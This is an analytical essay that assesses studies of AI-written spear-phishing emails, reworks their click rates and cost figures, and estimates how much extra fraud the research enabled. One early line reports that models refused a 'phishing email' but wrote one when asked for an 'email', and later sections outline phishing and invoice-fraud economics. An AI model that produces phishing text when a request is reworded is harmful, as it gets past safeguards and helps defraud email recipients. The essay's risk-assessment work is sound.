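Heiding and colleagues built a tool that searched the web for information about a person, wrote a profile and composed an email. It mainly used GPT-4o for the research and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the writing. Most models refused to write a "phishing email" but usually complied when asked for an "email".

The team recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. The counts below follow from the published percentages, and the last column gives the working time the team assumed in its cost estimates.

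| Email | Clicked the link | Click rate | Assumed time per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam (control) | 3 of 26 | 11.5% | 15 minutes |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54.2% | 30 minutes |
| Written by AI alone | 14 of 26 | 53.8% | 1 minute |
| Written by AI, corrected by people | 14 of 25 | 56.0% | 4 minutes 24 seconds |

AI beat the control email by 42 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 17 to 61. But the control email was a weak baseline. It advertised a $320 workshop starting in February 2024, which was long over when the emails were sent, since the expert email gave a deadline in November 2024. The expert email is a better baseline, and AI did no better than it. Heiding and colleagues describe the two as "on par", but with groups this small, AI could have been anywhere from 26 points worse to 25 points better.

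The comparison is even less certain because, in 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link mistakenly ran on through the last 25 words of the message. Eight of the 11 people who received these emails clicked, compared with five of the 13 who received the correct version.

The experts also wrote just one email, an invitation to join a research project, and sent it to everyone in their group, so it was not spear phishing. Yet the cost estimates count half an hour of work for every copy, and the journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), keeps that figure. At American wages and a middling rate of turning clicks into money, phishing by the experts loses $31 an hour and phishing with AI earns $66. If the half hour is divided among the 24 recipients, the experts earn about $48 an hour. Heiding and colleagues point out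 that one email would not suit a larger, more varied group, so the true cost lies between the two figures. Their claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable for large audiences depends heavily on how the half hour is counted.

The saving is much clearer when every email has to be different. In a test on four people, the team took about 34 minutes per person to research and write emails by hand, while the AI tool cost about four cents per email. The information it gathered was accurate and useful for 88% of participants and was about the wrong person for only 4%. But participants had told the team where they studied or worked and in what field, so they were easier to find than strangers.

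### What a click leaves out

A criminal profits from a click only if the victim then enters a password or makes a payment, and the criminal can get the money out. Heiding and colleagues had no good data on these steps, so they used the rates at which visitors to ordinary commercial websites become customers. The median was 2.35%, ranging from 0.6% for property to 7.9% for food and drink. They also left out the time needed to turn a click into money, and acknowledge that their profit estimates are therefore probably too high.

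One of the missing steps, entering login details, is easier to measure. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a study of roughly 9,000 employees at a large public university, used a phishing-simulation system that can log this step as well as clicks. An attacker who gets a password still hasn't obtained any money, and may not be able to log in if the account also requires a code from the owner's phone.

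The click rate depends on who receives the email. Heiding's participants had volunteered, and many were looking for research opportunities, but only 60 of the 101 showed any activity, so some may never have read the message. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 7,741 employees of a German university.

| Email | Delivered | Click rate |
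|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a person | 99 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues report a 10.0% click rate for the emails tailored by AI, but they calculate it from emails sent and the other three rates from emails delivered. They conclude that tailoring nearly triples the click rate. Part of that increase comes from a difference between the recipients, since most generic emails went to staff with no public information online. Among staff with such information, about 6.8% clicked on the generic AI email, so tailoring raised the rate by a factor of about 1.5. That figure is rough because only about 300 of these staff were sent the generic AI email.

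In this trial, unlike Heiding's, a researcher also wrote a different email to each target. The researcher spent seven minutes on each, using the same kind of public information as the AI, and got more than twice as many clicks per email as the AI did. But the AI system used small models that ran on the university team's computers, so a criminal with a leading model might do better. The staff had been warned that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered every click rate. The university had also set its spam filter to let the emails through.

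More personal detail did not always make the emails more effective. Staff who had the most information about them online clicked on 6.3% of the tailored AI emails, about half the rate for everyone else.

### Whether writing was the bottleneck

The assessment needs to cover two kinds of threat actor. A bulk spammer sends cheap emails to huge lists and takes a little money from each victim. A targeted fraudster impersonates a colleague or supplier to get one large payment, which is called business email compromise. For both, the harm is money stolen within twelve months of the paper's release in December 2024.

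Their baseline already included chatbots that wrote fluent emails. According to Czybik and colleagues, a researcher named Hazell had also used AI in 2023 to write tailored emails to more than 600 British members of parliament for a few cents each, but had not sent them. Heiding's paper added evidence from real recipients and described a tool that did the whole job, but the team withheld the detailed instructions it gave the AI. The paper could make two steps easier, research and writing.

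Lukošiūtė and Swanda doubt that writing was the bottleneck in phishing. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, recorded a rise in attacks until the spring of 2023, then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web domain names. ChatGPT had made fluent writing almost free a few months earlier, so the supply of domains apparently limited attacks more than the supply of text did.

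The fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because APWG counts phishing websites, and criminals who have to pay for domains may set up fewer sites but send just as many emails. Heiding and colleagues put the cost of fresh domains at about a cent per email. A fraudster who targets individuals would hardly notice that, but a spammer sending ten million emails would pay about $100,000, so the argument is stronger for bulk spammers.

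The main constraint on targeted fraud may be getting the money out. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) describes Scripted Sparrow, the dominant gang in business email compromise. The gang sends fake invoices for executive coaching, adds an invented email thread to make them look approved, and controls a vast network of bank accounts to receive the money. A gang that can reuse the same story has little need to write a new one for each target.

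A more convincing email can even earn a scammer less money. Herley argues in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* that scammers lose money on people who respond but never pay. An absurd story puts those people off early. Suppose each payment is $1,000 and each reply costs the scammer $20 in time. An absurd email that brings 20 replies and 5 payments earns $4,600, while a convincing one that brings 500 replies and 8 payments loses $2,000.

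Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on which emails succeed, so the familiar story may be all that inexperienced scammers can manage. Herley's argument also applies mainly to scams that require long conversations. A fake login page collects passwords without conversation, so extra visitors cost the scammer almost nothing. If AI handled each reply for $1, the convincing email in the example would earn $7,500 and the absurd one $4,980.

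### What criminals have done since

Criminals have adopted AI for writing emails. Okeke (2025) reports that a study by Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda found AI-written text in 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise messages by April 2025. The study examined messages instead of labelling whole gangs, as the withdrawn ransomware paper did. But spam includes ordinary unwanted advertising, and nobody can identify AI-written text with certainty. According to Columbia Engineering, attackers mainly used AI to correct spelling and grammar, and did not change their strategies.

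OpenAI and Google have also seen people use language models for phishing and for researching victims, according to reports that Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite. Those reports show that people use AI this way, but not how many more victims they reach as a result.

The spread of AI writing did not bring a comparable rise in phishing. APWG (2026) counted 3.8 million attacks in 2025, only about 1% more than in 2024. Phishing complaints to the FBI fell from about 300,000 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Microsoft detected about 10.7 million attempts at business email compromise in the first quarter of 2026, and most were generic, low-effort messages. These figures suggest that a shortage of good text had not been limiting bulk phishing, but they reveal little about tailored emails, which most criminals apparently were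 not sending.

Some newer figures, however, suggest that phishing is rising. APWG recorded 425,808 attacks in June 2026, the most in any month since April 2023 (597,789). Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* shows reports rising by 43% from the quarter ending in April 2026 to the next. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates as Initial Entry Method for Cyber-Attacks* (2026) reports that phishing started just over half of the incidents that the security company Cisco Talos investigated that spring, up from a third a quarter earlier. None of these figures separates AI-written emails from the rest, and the share in Talos's investigations could have risen because other kinds of attack became less common.

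The FBI's loss figures give a rough upper limit on the AI use that victims recognised. CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026) reports 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of nearly $893 million. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of that, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Even if all the remaining $261 million came from business email compromise, it would be less than 9% of the $3 billion that IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, lists for that crime. The true share could be higher, because victims often can't tell whether AI wrote an email.

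### An estimate for the bulk spammer

Suppose a spammer gets 100,000 emails a year into people's inboxes and already uses a chatbot to write generic ones. In Czybik's trial, 52% of staff had public information linked to their email addresses. About 6.8% of them clicked on the generic AI email and 10.4% on a tailored one. Among the other staff, 3.2% clicked on the generic AI email. If the spammer's list is similar, the numbers of clicks are:

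generic emails only: 52,000 × 0.068 + 48,000 × 0.032 ≈ 5,070

tailored where possible: 52,000 × 0.104 + 48,000 × 0.032 ≈ 6,940

At Heiding's middle rate of 2.35%, these clicks produce 119 paying victims without tailoring and 163 with it. Heiding and colleagues use an industry estimate of $136 per victim, so the 44 extra victims bring in about $6,000. Tailoring 52,000 emails at Czybik's figure of three cents each costs $1,560, so it is profitable at this rate. At the lowest rate of 0.6%, the extra victims bring in only about $1,530, and the spammer loses a little. Filters make tailoring less profitable still, because the spammer also pays to tailor emails that never arrive.

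The click rates and the cost of tailoring come from measurements. The number of emails, the similarity of the spammer's list to a university's staff, and the share of clicks that make money are assumptions.

### An estimate for the targeted fraudster

A targeted fraudster is more likely to be short of time than of addresses. Assume 1,000 working hours a year, and an hour spent on each person who responds, for example answering questions and preparing a false invoice. Assume also that people respond at the same rates as they clicked in Czybik's trial. Writing by hand takes seven minutes and gets a response from 24.2% of targets. With AI, the fraudster spends one minute and gets a response from 10.4%. The average time per target is then:

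by hand: 7 + 0.242 × 60 ≈ 21.5 minutes

with AI: 1 + 0.104 × 60 ≈ 7.2 minutes

In a year, the fraudster can approach about 2,790 people by hand and get 675 responses, or approach 8,290 with AI and get 862. If one response in 500 ends in a successful transfer, which is another guess, AI raises the number of frauds from 1.35 to 1.72 a year. The chance of success per target falls from about 0.05% to 0.02%, so an assessor who looked only at p1 − p0 would miss the increase in frauds.

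### From the method to the paper

These figures describe the method's effect if the actor uses it. We assume a one-in-four chance of that within the year, since most attacks were still generic in early 2026. The paper is responsible for only part of the effect, because the method's components were already on sale and Hazell had published a similar idea. We assume that the paper made the method available one month sooner than it would otherwise have been.

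| Successes per actor | Bulk spammer | Targeted fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| In a year without the method | 119 | 1.35 |
| Extra in a year if the actor uses it | 44 | 0.37 |
| Extra after allowing for the chance of use | 11 | 0.09 |
| Extra due to the paper | 0.9 | 0.008 |
| Range for the paper | 0–53 | 0–0.3 |

The best estimates are about $120 of extra theft per spammer and $500 per fraudster. The fraudster estimate uses $61,732, the average transfer that fraudsters requested in APWG's data for the second quarter of 2026, and assumes that they get all of it.

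The low end of each range is zero, because domains or bank accounts may limit the actor however good the emails are. The high end assumes that the actor certainly uses the method, that AI emails get as many clicks as emails tailored by a person, and that the paper made the method available three months sooner. For the fraudster, it also assumes that writing by hand takes 34 minutes, as in Heiding's test. The ranges span scenarios and are not confidence intervals.

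Crime statistics can't confirm estimates this small. Even if every spammer had the same one-in-four chance of using the result, the number of victims would rise by only about 9%. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2025* shows attacks falling by 21% in a single quarter, and it counts websites rather than victims.

### What would change the estimate

The most important missing evidence is on whether AI can handle the conversation after the first email. If it cut the fraudster's work on each response from an hour to six minutes, and responses were just as likely to end in payment, the same 1,000 hours would produce about 7.7 frauds instead of 1.35. The supply of bank accounts might then limit the number of frauds. Researchers could test this safely by asking consenting office workers to approve imaginary payments, and comparing how AI and a person perform from the first email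 to the approval.

Evidence from inside a criminal operation would also help. A seized server containing code that follows Heiding's design would raise the estimate of how much the paper itself contributed. Records of a gang turning away willing victims because it had run out of bank accounts would lower the estimate of how much harm improved emails add.

Better filters could reduce both actors' success. In Heiding's tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. But with so few legitimate emails, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%, which would make the filter unusable. The ordinary commercial filter at Czybik's university flagged one of 3,949 emails from the trial. If email providers could detect phishing nearly as well as Claude did, without many false alarms, most of the advantage of tailoring would disappear.

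### Questions for reviewers, funders and journalists

A reviewer with a day to assess a paper can ask:

- Which comparison is the attacker's real alternative? AI beat an out-of-date spam email by 42 points and the experts' email by none.
- How large a difference could the trial have missed? "On par" covered a range of about 50 points.
- Do the costs match what the researchers did? Charging half an hour for each copy of one email turned a profit into a loss.
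- Which steps between the measured result and the harm are guesses? Here, the step from a click to money varied thirteenfold.
- What would still limit each actor if the improved step were free?

A funder deciding before there are results can ask:

- Is there evidence that the project will ease a bottleneck? For bulk phishing, domains may matter more than text.
- Will the trial include a skilled person doing the same task? Czybik's 100 handwritten emails took less than 12 hours and showed that people still did better.
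- Can the researchers safely measure the steps after the click?
- Would a later stage, such as automating the conversation with the victim, add much more risk and need a separate decision?

A journalist on deadline can ask:

- Better than what, and among how many people?
- Did anyone lose money, or did they only click?
- Do the crime figures count emails, websites, complaints or victims? In 2025, APWG's count rose slightly while the FBI's was well below its 2023 level.
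- Does "AI-written" mean that AI chose and researched the victim, or that it corrected the spelling?
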